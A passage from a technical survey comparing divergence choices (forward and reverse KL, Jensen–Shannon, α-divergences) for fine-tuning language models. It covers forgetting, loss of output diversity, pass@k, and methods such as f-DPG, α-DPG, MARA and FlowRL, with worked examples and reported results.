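The filtered distribution gives unacceptable texts a probability of exactly zero, which no language model can do. In the running example, if a model gives A a probability of 0.001, A contributes 0.001 × log(0.001/0) to the reverse KL, which is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the probability were one in a billion. The reverse KL is therefore infinite for every language model and can't be used to rank them, and any sampled text that fails the filter has a pseudo-reward of minus infinity.

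The other three divergences remain usable, because their pseudo-rewards have finite limits as p/π approaches zero.

To use reverse KL with a pass-or-fail requirement, a developer can replace the filter with a tilted distribution by giving acceptable texts a reward of 1 and choosing a positive β, but this changes the target. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the weight of each acceptable text by e^10, or about 22,000. If the requirement is a word that appears in one of every thousand base-model texts, 96% of the target's texts contain it. If the word appears in only eight of every million, the share is 15%, and a model that matched the target perfectly would still usually omit the word.

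### The experiments on GPT-2

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences mainly on the same 117-million-parameter GPT-2 that Khalifa and colleagues used. These experiments held the target fixed while changing the divergence, unlike the earlier comparison with Ziegler's method.

In the sentiment task, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a text was positive, with β = 0.1. The target therefore multiplied the base model's probability by the tenth power of the classifier's output. A text that the classifier rated at 0.5 received about a thousandth of the weight of one rated at 1. Such a target gives many texts very low probability, and reverse KL is most sensitive to such texts.

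The result was close to the textbook account. Training on reverse KL gave by far the lowest reverse KL and the most positive texts, but the model moved far from GPT-2 and did badly on the other three divergences. The other variants reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. The first three columns of numbers below come from this task. Overlap is Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the samples share, and perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a separate language model.

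| Training divergence | Entropy, sentiment | Overlap, sentiment | Perplexity, sentiment | Texts with the required word | Overlap, word tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159 | 0.62 | 59 | 45% | 0.66 |
| Total variation | 158 | 0.65 | 59 | 60% | 0.67 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 158 | 0.64 | 60 | 66% | 0.67 |
| Reverse KL | 151 | 0.70 | 53 | 60% | 0.66 |

The reverse KL model produced more predictable text, but its samples were more alike. Go and colleagues conclude that it had captured only part of the target distribution.

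In the word tasks, the required word was "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" or "Wikileaks". Go and colleagues used both filtered and tilted targets, but used reverse KL only with the tilted ones. Surprisingly, forward KL lost to every other variant available for the target, even when they measured the result by forward KL, the divergence it was trained to reduce. Reverse KL had somewhat lower entropy on these tasks, but its samples overlapped no more than the others', so mode-seeking did not always cause a visible loss of variety.

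Go and colleagues suspect that noise in forward KL's pseudo-rewards explains its worse performance. Their other tests support this explanation, though larger batches reduced the noise without removing forward KL's disadvantage. They had also chosen the training settings to suit forward KL, which should have helped it. But f-DPG draws every sample from the current model, which may have hurt forward KL, since Parshakova and colleagues had found its training more reliable with a separate proposal distribution. The experiments show that forward KL is a poor choice for f-DPG, but not how it would have performed with a separate proposal.

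Two debiasing tasks gave different results. The first was to tune the model so that half of the scientists in its biographies were women. Forward KL did worst, and reverse KL came closest to the target, although its entropy was lower. The second task used a classifier that scores how favorably a text describes a group. GPT-2's average score for texts about Muslims was 68% of its average for texts about Christians, and the target was to make the two equal. Tuning raised the ratio to 80% on average across the variants. Total variation did poorly on this task because the base model was already fairly near the target, so the fixed-size pseudo-rewards of total variation mostly added noise.

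Go and colleagues tuned a small T5 model for summarization, using the same named-entity requirements as the *disco* experiment. Its summaries named more entities consistent with the source and became more similar to human-written summaries, which were not used in training. They also tuned a model to write Python code that compiles. In both tasks, tuning with Jensen–Shannon divergence brought the model closer to the target than tuning with forward KL.

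On the tasks for which Go and colleagues plotted sentiment or constraint satisfaction against diversity, reverse KL tended to give high satisfaction and low diversity, while forward KL tended to give low satisfaction and high diversity. No other variant beat Jensen–Shannon on both measures in any of these tasks, and they recommend it as a reasonable default. They repeated the sentiment task with larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Sentiment scores rose with size, but the order of the divergences stayed much the same, so the choice still mattered in the larger models they tested.

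In a separate experiment, Go and colleagues tested what happens when the model can match the target exactly. They started with a GPT-2 already tuned on film reviews and used the original GPT-2, which has the same architecture, as the target. Under reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply at first, as mode-seeking would predict, but then recovered, and the model went on to cover the rest of the target. Progress was steady under total variation and Jensen–Shannon. Under forward KL it was slow, and the model even moved away from the target as measured by total variation.

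Reverse KL therefore does not have to produce a narrow model. In this case the loss of variety was temporary, and a developer who stopped training early would have mistaken it for the final result. However, developers rarely know whether their network can represent a given target, and a low-entropy model halfway through training looks the same whether or not it can.

Later work has used divergences beyond these four. Kruszewski and colleagues, for instance, trained theorem provers with α-divergences, which form a continuous range between the two KL directions. All of these methods change how the model approaches a stated target, whereas replacing the KL divergence in the penalty to the base model changes the target itself.

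### Which direction preserves earlier abilities

Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes a forward KL, usually causes more forgetting than KL-penalized reinforcement learning, which minimizes a reverse KL. The names "mass-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL suggest the opposite, that forward KL should be better at preserving what a model can already do.

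In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. They trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama on general knowledge questions. Supervised training on answers from a larger model raised accuracy by 11 points but lowered average accuracy on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised accuracy by 14.6 points and left the other tasks almost unchanged.

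To explain this, they simulated a target made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. Supervised training used samples only from the new curve, while reinforcement learning used the model's own samples. When the model was a single bell curve, the textbook account held. Once the model had learned the new task to a fixed standard, its overlap with the old curve had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two bell curves, the first already near the old knowledge, the order reversed. Forward KL stretched the second curve and drew probability away from the first, which lowered the overlap by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first largely intact.

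Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Let w be the share of old behavior in the model's output. In the simplest version, the old and new behaviors never produce the same output, and the model can already reproduce both perfectly, so training only has to choose w. If the data contain only new behavior, the forward KL is

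KL(new||model) = −log(1 − w).

This is 0.69 at w = 0.5, 0.11 at w = 0.1 and zero at w = 0. The best model keeps none of the old behavior, even though keeping it would have required no extra capacity. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove the same result for any two distinct distributions, including ones that overlap.

For reverse KL, they use a target that includes old behavior in some share w₀. In the simplest version, the divergence is then

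w log( w/w₀ ) + (1 − w) log( (1 − w)/(1 − w₀) ),

which is zero only at w = w₀, so the best model keeps the old behavior in the intended proportion. They also prove that training puts little pressure on an old component that is already correct. For bell curves of equal shape whose centers are δ standard deviations apart, the bound on this pressure contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), which is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8.

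The two theorems use different targets as well as different directions of KL, so they don't establish that reverse KL preserves old behavior and forward KL loses it. Other results in the same paper show that whether the old behavior survives depends on the target. If old examples make up 10% of the training data, the forward KL optimum keeps exactly 10% old behavior. If the target contains only new behavior, every smooth, strictly convex f-divergence, including reverse KL, has its optimum at w = 0, where none of the old behavior remains.

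The advantage of KL-penalized tuning is that its target is the base model's distribution reweighted by reward. Old behavior therefore remains in the target unless its reward is too low, and nobody has to collect examples of it. The objective for supervised training on a new dataset has no term for the base model.

The direction of the KL divergence still affects the path training takes. Under reverse KL, training uses only the model's own samples. If old behavior has fallen to 1% of the output, a batch of 64 samples contains none of it about half the time and so gives no direct signal to restore it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan suggest drawing a small fraction of each batch from old examples and reweighting the samples to keep the average gradient the same. With 10% old examples, the chance that a batch contains no old behavior falls below one in a thousand, and no sample's weight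 exceeds 1.11.

The theorems about drift assume Gaussians of equal shape and a model that already has a separate, correctly placed component for the old behavior. A language model has no labeled component for old abilities, and it uses the same parameters for old and new tasks. The proof that reverse KL training converges quickly applies only near the optimum.

Theory and experiments are also in some tension over the role of the KL penalty. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyze TTT-Discover, a method that continues to tune a model while it works on a single hard problem. Even though the method learns from the model's own samples, the old behavior's share still falls to zero if the new behavior earns more reward and the penalty is too weak. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow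 instructions. They attribute the limited forgetting to the use of the model's own samples. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when they generated new samples from the current model at the start of each pass through the data, but correct samples from the initial model alone were not enough.

The two findings can both be true because they concern different kinds of old behavior. In the mixture model, old and new behaviors compete for probability in the same output distribution, like two ways of answering one prompt. Chen and colleagues measured old abilities on other prompts, where a gain on the new task doesn't directly take probability away. Forgetting on those prompts depends on how much changes to shared parameters affect them. Shenfeld and colleagues proposed that the KL divergence from the base model on the new task predicts this forgetting, but Chen and colleagues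 report that it did not always do so in their experiments.

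## Whether diversity is lost through the reward, the target or the divergence

A model tuned with a verifier often beats its base model when each gets one attempt at a problem but loses when each gets hundreds. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability ρ, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − ρ)^k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, while the tuned model solves one 99% of the time and the other 0.01% of the time. Tuning has raised pass@1 from 10% to about 50% but lowered pass@256 from nearly 100% to 51%.

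Pass@k measures variety only indirectly. On a single problem, a model that can produce only one proof gets the same score as a model that can produce twenty, if they succeed equally often. The dispute is therefore about both the loss of problems the model can solve in practice and the loss of variety among its correct answers to a given problem.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning reduces diversity. Kruszewski and colleagues blame the divergence that training minimizes. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the target distribution. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the expected-reward objective and the way a model learns from it.

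### The case against the divergence

With a verifier, the target of KL-penalized tuning approaches the filtered distribution as β approaches zero. Kruszewski and colleagues prove this by calculating the total variation between the two, which is

(1 − Z) e^(−1/β) / ( Z + (1 − Z) e^(−1/β) ),

where Z is the chance that the base model answers correctly. This is also the tilted distribution's error rate. In the four-reply example, with a verifier that scores B, C and D alike, Z is 0.40 and the total variation is 0.36 at β = 1 but only 0.00007 at β = 0.1. At common settings the target thus keeps nearly all the variety that the base model had among its correct answers. Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the loss must occur on the way to the target, and they attribute it to the mode-seeking reverse KL.

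Their alternative, α-DPG, is f-DPG with a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 toward reverse KL as α approaches 1. Up to a constant factor, the pseudo-reward is

( p(x)/π(x) )^(1−α) − 1.

A wrong answer always gets a pseudo-reward of −1. For the earlier model that gives B too often (0.90, against a target of 0.75), the pseudo-reward at α = 0 is −0.17 for B and 1.5 for C and D. At α = 0.999, the pseudo-rewards for B and the other two differ by only 0.001, so the update is almost the same as REINFORCE with a right-or-wrong reward.

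Kruszewski and colleagues also separate the cost of errors from the cost of wrong proportions. If s is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and π′ is the model with its wrong answers removed, then

D_α(π, p) = (1 − s^α) / ( α(1 − α) ) + s^α D_α(π′, p).

The table applies this to two imperfect models in the four-reply example. One has the right proportions but gives the wrong answer A 5% of the time, and the other always gives B.

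| α | Right proportions, 5% errors | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 0.05 | infinite |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.999 | 50 | 0.29 |

At low α, losing C and D is much worse than making a few errors. Near α = 1, the errors are worse and the error term grows without limit, so minimizing the divergence comes to mean maximizing the share of correct answers.

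### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek that writes proofs in Lean. They used about 10,000 solvable problems and held out 200 for testing. Training lasted 200 steps, each using 512 generated proofs, four per problem. The last column of the table shows how varied the lemmas in the proofs were, measured as entropy in nats.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Variety of lemmas |
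|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

GRPO without a penalty starts far ahead of the base model, but the base model overtakes it at about 16 attempts. Given 256 attempts, GRPO solves 162 of the 200 problems, the base model solves 173, and α-DPG with α = 0.25 solves 177. Of the problems that the base model solved less than 80% of the time, many became easy after GRPO, but others became unsolvable within 256 attempts. After α-DPG with α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, GRPO produced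 the same proof in all 16 attempts.

The results show that α controls a tradeoff between first-attempt accuracy and coverage. They are weaker evidence that reverse KL causes the loss of coverage. The GRPO run that lost coverage had no KL penalty, so it wasn't minimizing a reverse KL to any tilted distribution. The run with β = 0.1 had such a target, at least approximately, and it solved 174 problems, one more than the base model. A bonus for unlikely correct proofs gave almost the same scores as α = 0.9, so changing the reward can move a model along the same tradeoff.

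The model trained with α = 0.25 solved only four more problems than the base model, and the evidence comes from one prover and one dataset. Training at low α was unstable until Kruszewski and colleagues capped the pseudo-reward at 10.

### The case against the target

GX-Chen and colleagues ask what the model would look like if training worked perfectly. For KL-penalized tuning it would be the tilted distribution. Dividing its probability for one output by its probability for another cancels the partition function:

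p(x) / p(y) = ( a(x) / a(y) ) · exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β ).

So the relative probability of two outputs depends only on their odds under the base model, the gap between their rewards, and β.

If the base model gives two outputs equal probability, a small reward gap can make the target favor one almost exclusively. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward output about 10^43 times as likely as the other. A reward model almost never gives two texts exactly the same score, so at such settings the target consists almost entirely of the highest-scoring text.

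If two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential factor is one, so they keep their old odds whatever β is. A verifier gives B and C the same reward, so B stays 3.75 times as likely as C. Lowering β removes wrong answers but does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, β determines which output the target favors. In the four-reply example with graded rewards, D scores 0.2 more than B but is 15 times less likely under the base model. The target gives them equal probability when 0.2/β = ln 15, so β is about 0.074. It favors B when β is higher than this and D when β is lower.

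GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal if all its high-reward outputs have high probability. By this definition, the filtered distribution is not multimodal whenever the base model gives one correct answer much more probability than the others. Yet Kruszewski and colleagues adopt the filtered distribution because it preserves the base model's variety. Whether it counts as a loss of diversity depends on whether the base model's proportions are worth keeping.

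### Rewarding rare answers more

The remedy of GX-Chen and colleagues, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the target gives all good outputs equal probability. The developer sets a threshold τ for a good output. From each batch, the algorithm picks an anchor z, the good output that the base model considers most likely. Outputs below the threshold keep their rewards, and each good output x gets

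r̄(x) = r(z) + β ( log a(z) − log a(x) ).

Substituting this into the tilted distribution gives a(x) exp(r̄(x)/β) = a(z) exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good output. In the four-reply example, with τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the anchor is B. The new rewards are 1 for B, 1.13 for C and 1.27 for D, and the target gives each a third of the probability. D's original reward of 1.2 no longer matters, because MARA treats everything above the threshold as equally good.

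In the clearest experiment, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model had to produce either 1 or 2 and received a reward of 1 for either answer. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs, across several values of β, ended with the model giving only one of the two answers. In many of the runs with MARA, the model produced the two numbers about equally often and was still correct almost every time.

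This experiment also shows a limit of the diagnosis. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred, but the rest settled on 2. With equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's odds, so 1 remains more likely than 2. The runs that ended with only 2 must therefore have missed their target, and a run that ended with only 1 matched its target only if the base model almost never wrote 2.

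GX-Chen and colleagues compared MARA on open-ended chat with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE whose baseline is the mean reward of the other replies in the group. Scores from a reward model not used in training were 1.28 for RLOO, 1.45 for MARA with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 for MARA with a forward KL penalty. The counts of functionally distinct answers were 3.88, 4.14 and 4.62 respectively, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning was nearly the same for all three and lower than the base model's. In drug design, MARA found about 4% more unique high-reward molecules than the existing method on each of two tasks at the lower of two reward thresholds, but structural variety did not clearly increase.

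Giving every good text equal probability would have strange results if training ever achieved it. A correct solution stays correct after a harmless extra sentence, and there are far more long texts than short ones, so most of the probability would go to long, odd solutions. Without a length limit, the good texts could not all have equal probability. MARA also discards the base model's proportions, which Kim and colleagues value in the filtered distribution, so their true and false sentences about potatoes would become equally likely. The method makes most sense where the threshold captures everything that matters about an answer.

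### The case against expected reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu study what happens during training. They use exact gradients and give each outcome its own adjustable score, as in the earlier REINFORCE example. With J as the expected reward, log(π(x)/π(y)) then changes at the rate

π(x)(r(x) − J) − π(y)(r(y) − J).

The same effect lets B pull ahead of C when a verifier scores them equally, and B's lead then makes its next updates even larger. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable when the objective is expected reward, regardless of the exploration method and with or without a KL penalty.

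For expected reward alone, this is nearly right. With a verifier, the drift slows as errors become rare, but in the four-reply example it never stops. B is about 33 times as likely as C when the error rate reaches 1% and about 320 times as likely when it reaches 0.01%, which takes roughly a hundred times as long. If every reply were correct from the start, all the advantages would be zero and exact gradients would cause no drift.

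The claim about KL penalties is wrong for a fixed positive β. The penalty changes the reward in the equation, and at the tilted distribution every reply has the same penalized reward. The drift is therefore zero there, and B is still only 3.75 times as likely as C. A weak penalty may take a very long time to restore these proportions.

To remove the feedback, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability and treat the result as fixed during the update. The average update becomes

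Σ π(x) ( r(x)/π(x) ) ∇ log π(x) = Σ r(x) ∇ log π(x),

and the model settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. With a verifier, B, C and D each get a third. Although Sinha and colleagues present this as a correction to reward maximization, it is the distributional policy gradient with P(x) = r(x). It minimizes the forward KL to a target proportional to reward, and the base model has no place in that target unless the developer adds a penalty. The remedy thus changes the target and the divergence together, so its success can't show which of them was at fault.

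In practice, the algorithm estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in a group of samples. If 12 of 16 replies give one correct answer and 3 give another correct answer, each reply's reward becomes 1.33 for the first answer and 5.33 for the second, so both answers contribute the same total. Different wordings of an answer count as one outcome, so the method avoids MARA's problem with long texts, but it needs a program that can tell when two replies are the same in substance.

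Sinha and colleagues tested their version of GRPO on HypoSpace, a benchmark where many hypotheses fit the evidence and a program can list them all. Compared with ordinary GRPO, their version raised the share of valid causal graphs found from 16% to 44%, of valid three-dimensional structures from 32% to 90%, and of valid Boolean programs from 10% to 61%. Its result for causal graphs ranged from 18% to 44%, depending on the group size and the lower limit on estimated probabilities.

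The drug design results of Sinha and colleagues are harder to interpret. On one task, their method found 1,478 molecules above the threshold, while the standard method, REINVENT, found one. But GX-Chen and colleagues, who took a reward function with the same name from the same source, report that REINVENT found 100 such molecules after only about 1,400 reward evaluations. In Sinha and colleagues' runs, it had not found 100 after 5,000 evaluations. The two groups must have set up REINVENT differently, which may explain most of the large margin.

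Turner and Einhorn had earlier proposed a related diagnosis in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, arguing that a fixed reward can keep reinforcing the same action forever. Their version of the update equation subtracts a prediction of the reward for the action taken, so the reinforcement ends once the prediction is accurate. In their example with two words, whose rewards are 1 and 0.5, the higher-reward word ends up with a probability of about 62%, as it would under the tilted distribution at β = 1. A small transformer trained this way on a repeated prisoner's dilemma did not collapse, but its behavior varied between runs and may have been drifting toward random choice. One commenter objected that collapse is sometimes desirable, as when the choice is between saving a life and committing a murder.

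### Changing the penalty instead of the fit

α-DPG changes the divergence that measures how far the model is from its target. Changing the penalty for moving away from the base model instead changes the target itself, as GX-Chen and colleagues make explicit in the revised version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026).

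If the penalty is the forward KL, β KL(a||π), the optimum is

π(x) = β a(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The table compares the two penalties in the four-reply example with graded rewards and β = 0.1.

| | Base model | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.60 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| B (reward 1) | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
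| C (reward 1) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| D (reward 1.2) | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

"Mass-covering" describes the last column poorly. The forward penalty averages over the base model's replies, so it prevents A from disappearing. But it only weakly penalizes overproducing D, which the base model rarely gives, and D ends up with three quarters of the probability. B is still 3.75 times as likely as C. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this penalty does not in general follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target.

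With rewards of 0 and 1, the forward penalty offers some protection. At the optimum, every text keeps at least β/(1 + β) of its base probability, or 9% at β = 0.1, while the reverse penalty can make a wrong answer tens of thousands of times less likely. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties for this purpose, describing them as a way to rehearse the model's existing knowledge. These penalties gave higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO in experiments on mathematics and database queries, using Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The paper identifies the usual reverse KL penalty as a primary cause of lost diversity.

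Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found the opposite on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With one of their two KL estimators, the reverse penalty gave a higher pass@16 than the forward penalty on five of six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH500 (84.8% against 75.6%). They suspect that the forward penalty kept the model's output more random than is useful for mathematics.

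Part of the conflict may come from how people implement the penalty. GRPO usually adds u − log u − 1 to the loss for each sampled token, where u is the token's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the tuned model. The average of this expression is the reverse KL. But its derivative is (1 − u) ∇ log π, and averaging that over the tuned model's samples gives the gradient of the forward KL for the next token. Many developers who meant to penalize reverse KL may therefore have penalized something closer to forward KL, a possibility that GX-Chen and colleagues also mention. This makes it risky to attribute GRPO's behavior to reverse KL.

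The usual penalty also ignores the effect of a token on the KL cost of later tokens. Yao and colleagues add this missing term. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a pass@16 of 53% without a penalty, 51% with the usual one and 64% with the corrected one. A four-billion-parameter model did best with the usual penalty, at 47%, against 41% with the correction and 29% with none. When they instead subtracted the penalty from the reward before GRPO normalized it, training collapsed at all three model sizes. (GRPO without a penalty still beat the base model's pass@16 on every benchmark here, so tuning doesn't always reduce coverage at 16 attempts.)

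Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report that in long runs GRPO eventually suffered a sudden drop in accuracy with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty, as did three methods without a penalty. They prove that, if one solution strategy has a large enough reward advantage relative to β, the optimum under either penalty gives that strategy nearly all the probability. Their remedy is to prompt the model with several strategies during training and penalize unequal growth among them. With this method, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@128 on AIME 2026 was 33 points higher than with the best of the other methods. The prompts alone improved accuracy little or not at all.

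*SAGE* keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference model to encourage less common strategies where several solution paths look plausible. Like MARA, it changes the target but not the fitting method.

### Which losses each cause can explain

Exact samples from the filtered distribution are all correct, so its pass@1 and pass@256 would both be 100% on every problem that the base model can solve at all. For any positive β, the exact tilted distribution also solves each of these problems more often than the base model does. Even a model that always gave the same correct answer would have a perfect pass@k. So if tuning lowers pass@256 on problems that the base model can solve, the cause is the tuned model's failure to match the target, not the target itself. Either training stopped too early or went wrong, or the network could not learn the right distribution for every problem, including problems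 it never saw in training.

A good target can still lead to lost coverage. Suppose, for example, that a base model uses each of two proof methods half the time. Half of all problems can be solved by either method, 40% only by method 1 and 10% only by method 2. The network can't distinguish the problems, so training can only set how often it uses each method overall.

| Tuning | Use of method 1 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
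|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Forward KL to the filtered distribution | 65% | 80% | 100% |
| Reward with reverse KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 95% | 89% | 100% |
| Reward with reverse KL penalty, β = 0.01 | almost 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Reward alone | 100% | 90% | 90% |

A verifier gives every correct proof the same reward, but the methods have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. The network can only adjust the probability of each method, so the gap in average reward again has an exponential effect. At β = 0.01 it practically eliminates method 2, and with it the solutions to the 10% of problems that need that method. This resembles the Lean results, in which GRPO without a penalty lost coverage while a strong penalty and forward KL both preserved it. The example also partly supports Kruszewski and colleagues, since forward KL avoids the loss with the same target, but reverse KL causes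 the loss only when β is small.

Narrowness among correct answers to one problem is different, because the target can cause it directly. GX-Chen and colleagues are clearly right that with graded rewards and very low β, even perfect training would produce nearly identical answers. With a verifier, the target is exactly as varied as the base model's own correct answers. If the tuned model's correct answers are less varied than that, the cause lies in training, and the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe is a good candidate.

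One could separate these causes using problems that the base model solves fairly often, since discarding its wrong answers leaves plenty of exact samples from the filtered distribution. Suppose another model is tuned with a verifier and a small positive β. If its correct answers are as varied as these samples, any narrowness comes from the target. If they are less varied, one can train further models toward the same target with different divergences, and toward different targets with the same divergence. The remedies of GX-Chen and colleagues and of Sinha and colleagues have not been tested this way.

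A remaining question is whether a divergence causes narrowness through its optimum or through the path of training. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during a run. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the path matters. But a short run might keep more variety only because it started with more. A stronger test would train two models to convergence at the same high α, one starting from a varied model and the other from a narrow one. If they end up alike, the optimum is responsible. Such runs must be long, because in Go and colleagues' test with a reachable target, the model trained with reverse KL first narrowed and then recovered. The comparison with exact samples also takes a lot of compute on the hardest problems, where lost coverage matters most. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, each exact sample requires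 generating about a thousand proofs.

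## Newer matching methods tested against reward maximizers

The experiments on GPT-2 evaluated matching methods mainly by how closely they matched a target and how varied their outputs were. Since 2025, several papers have claimed that matching also produces more correct answers in mathematics and code, where a verifier supplies the reward and maximizing it ought to work best. Much of this work builds on FlowRL or uses it as a baseline.

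### FlowRL step by step

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) takes its loss from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build objects such as molecules piece by piece and learn to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward. The probability can be pictured as a fluid. An amount Z enters at the start, divides at every choice, and should reach each finished object in an amount equal to its reward. Only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text, so for language models the condition is Z π(x) = R(x), where π(x) is the model's probability of producing text x and R(x) is the amount that x should receive.

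Zhu and colleagues set R(x) = a(x) exp(c r(x)) with c > 0, which makes the target the tilted distribution with β = 1/c. Training repeats four steps.

1. Draw eight answers to a prompt and score them. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score and divide by the standard deviation, which gives r̂(x).
2. Estimate log Z for this prompt with a small extra network, which reads the language model's internal representation of the prompt.
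3. Compute each answer's mismatch, log Z + log π(x) − c r̂(x) − log a(x). It is zero when the flow balances.
4. Square the mismatch, and adjust the language model and the extra network to reduce it.

log π(x) is a sum over every token in an answer, and answers can be 8,000 tokens long, which made the gradients explode. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide log π(x) and log a(x) by the number of tokens. Because they reuse each batch for several updates, they also weight each answer by how much its probability has changed since the model generated it, and they keep this weight within fixed limits. They set c to 15.

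The experiments tuned Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and a DeepSeek model on code. The comparison methods included PPO, which predates GRPO and trains a second network to predict rewards.

| | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics benchmarks, 7 billion parameters | 23.0% | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| Six mathematics benchmarks, 32 billion parameters | 22.7% | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% |
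| LiveCodeBench, 7 billion parameters | 30.7% | 35.1% | 32.8% | 37.4% |
| Codeforces rating, 7 billion parameters | 887 | 1403 | 1314 | 1549 |

FlowRL's lead over GRPO is not consistent across benchmarks. On the AMC 2023 mathematics benchmark, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, the larger model's score fell from 27.0% before tuning to 19.0% after GRPO, which suggests that something besides a lack of variety was wrong with that run.

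The percentages in the table are averages over 16 attempts, so they estimate pass@1, which variety by itself does not raise. On LiveCodeBench, FlowRL led GRPO by 4.7 points at one attempt and 4.0 at sixteen. If this lead came from covering more solutions, it should grow with the number of attempts.

Zhu and colleagues measured variety more directly by asking GPT-4o-mini to rate, from 1 to 5, how many different approaches appeared among 16 attempts at a competition problem. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the best of the other methods. But GPT-4o-mini rated all the attempts, so a wrong approach counted as much as a right one.

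### GFlowRL and larger models

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, argue that the extra network does more harm than good. It starts from random weights and has only a few hundred steps to learn log Z for every prompt. In one FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. Replacing the network's output with random numbers slightly raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score, from 35.6% to 36.2%. It lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 48.4% to 44.7%, but that model still beat PPO.

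Noise may work in place of log Z because an error in log Z shifts every answer's mismatch by the same amount. Like a baseline, the error cancels out on average when the samples come from the current model, although dividing by length makes the cancellation inexact. The noise was also small, with a standard deviation of 1, while c r̂(x) is 15 for a correct answer in a group that is half right. However, a version with a constant in place of log Z reached only 25.3%, which doesn't fit this explanation, because a constant should be no worse than noise.

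GFlowRL estimates log Z by averaging c r(x) + log a(x) − log π(x) over the group of answers. The expected value of this average is log Z − KL(π||p), so the estimate is correct once the model matches its target. Without the division by length, an answer's mismatch is the group's mean KL-penalized reward minus its own, up to scale. Reducing the squared mismatch makes answers with above-average penalized reward more likely and the rest less likely. GFlowRL therefore uses, in effect, the penalized reward of Ziegler and colleagues with a group-mean baseline like GRPO's. It also caps extreme mismatches, and without the cap the smaller model's score fell from 40.9% to 37.0%.

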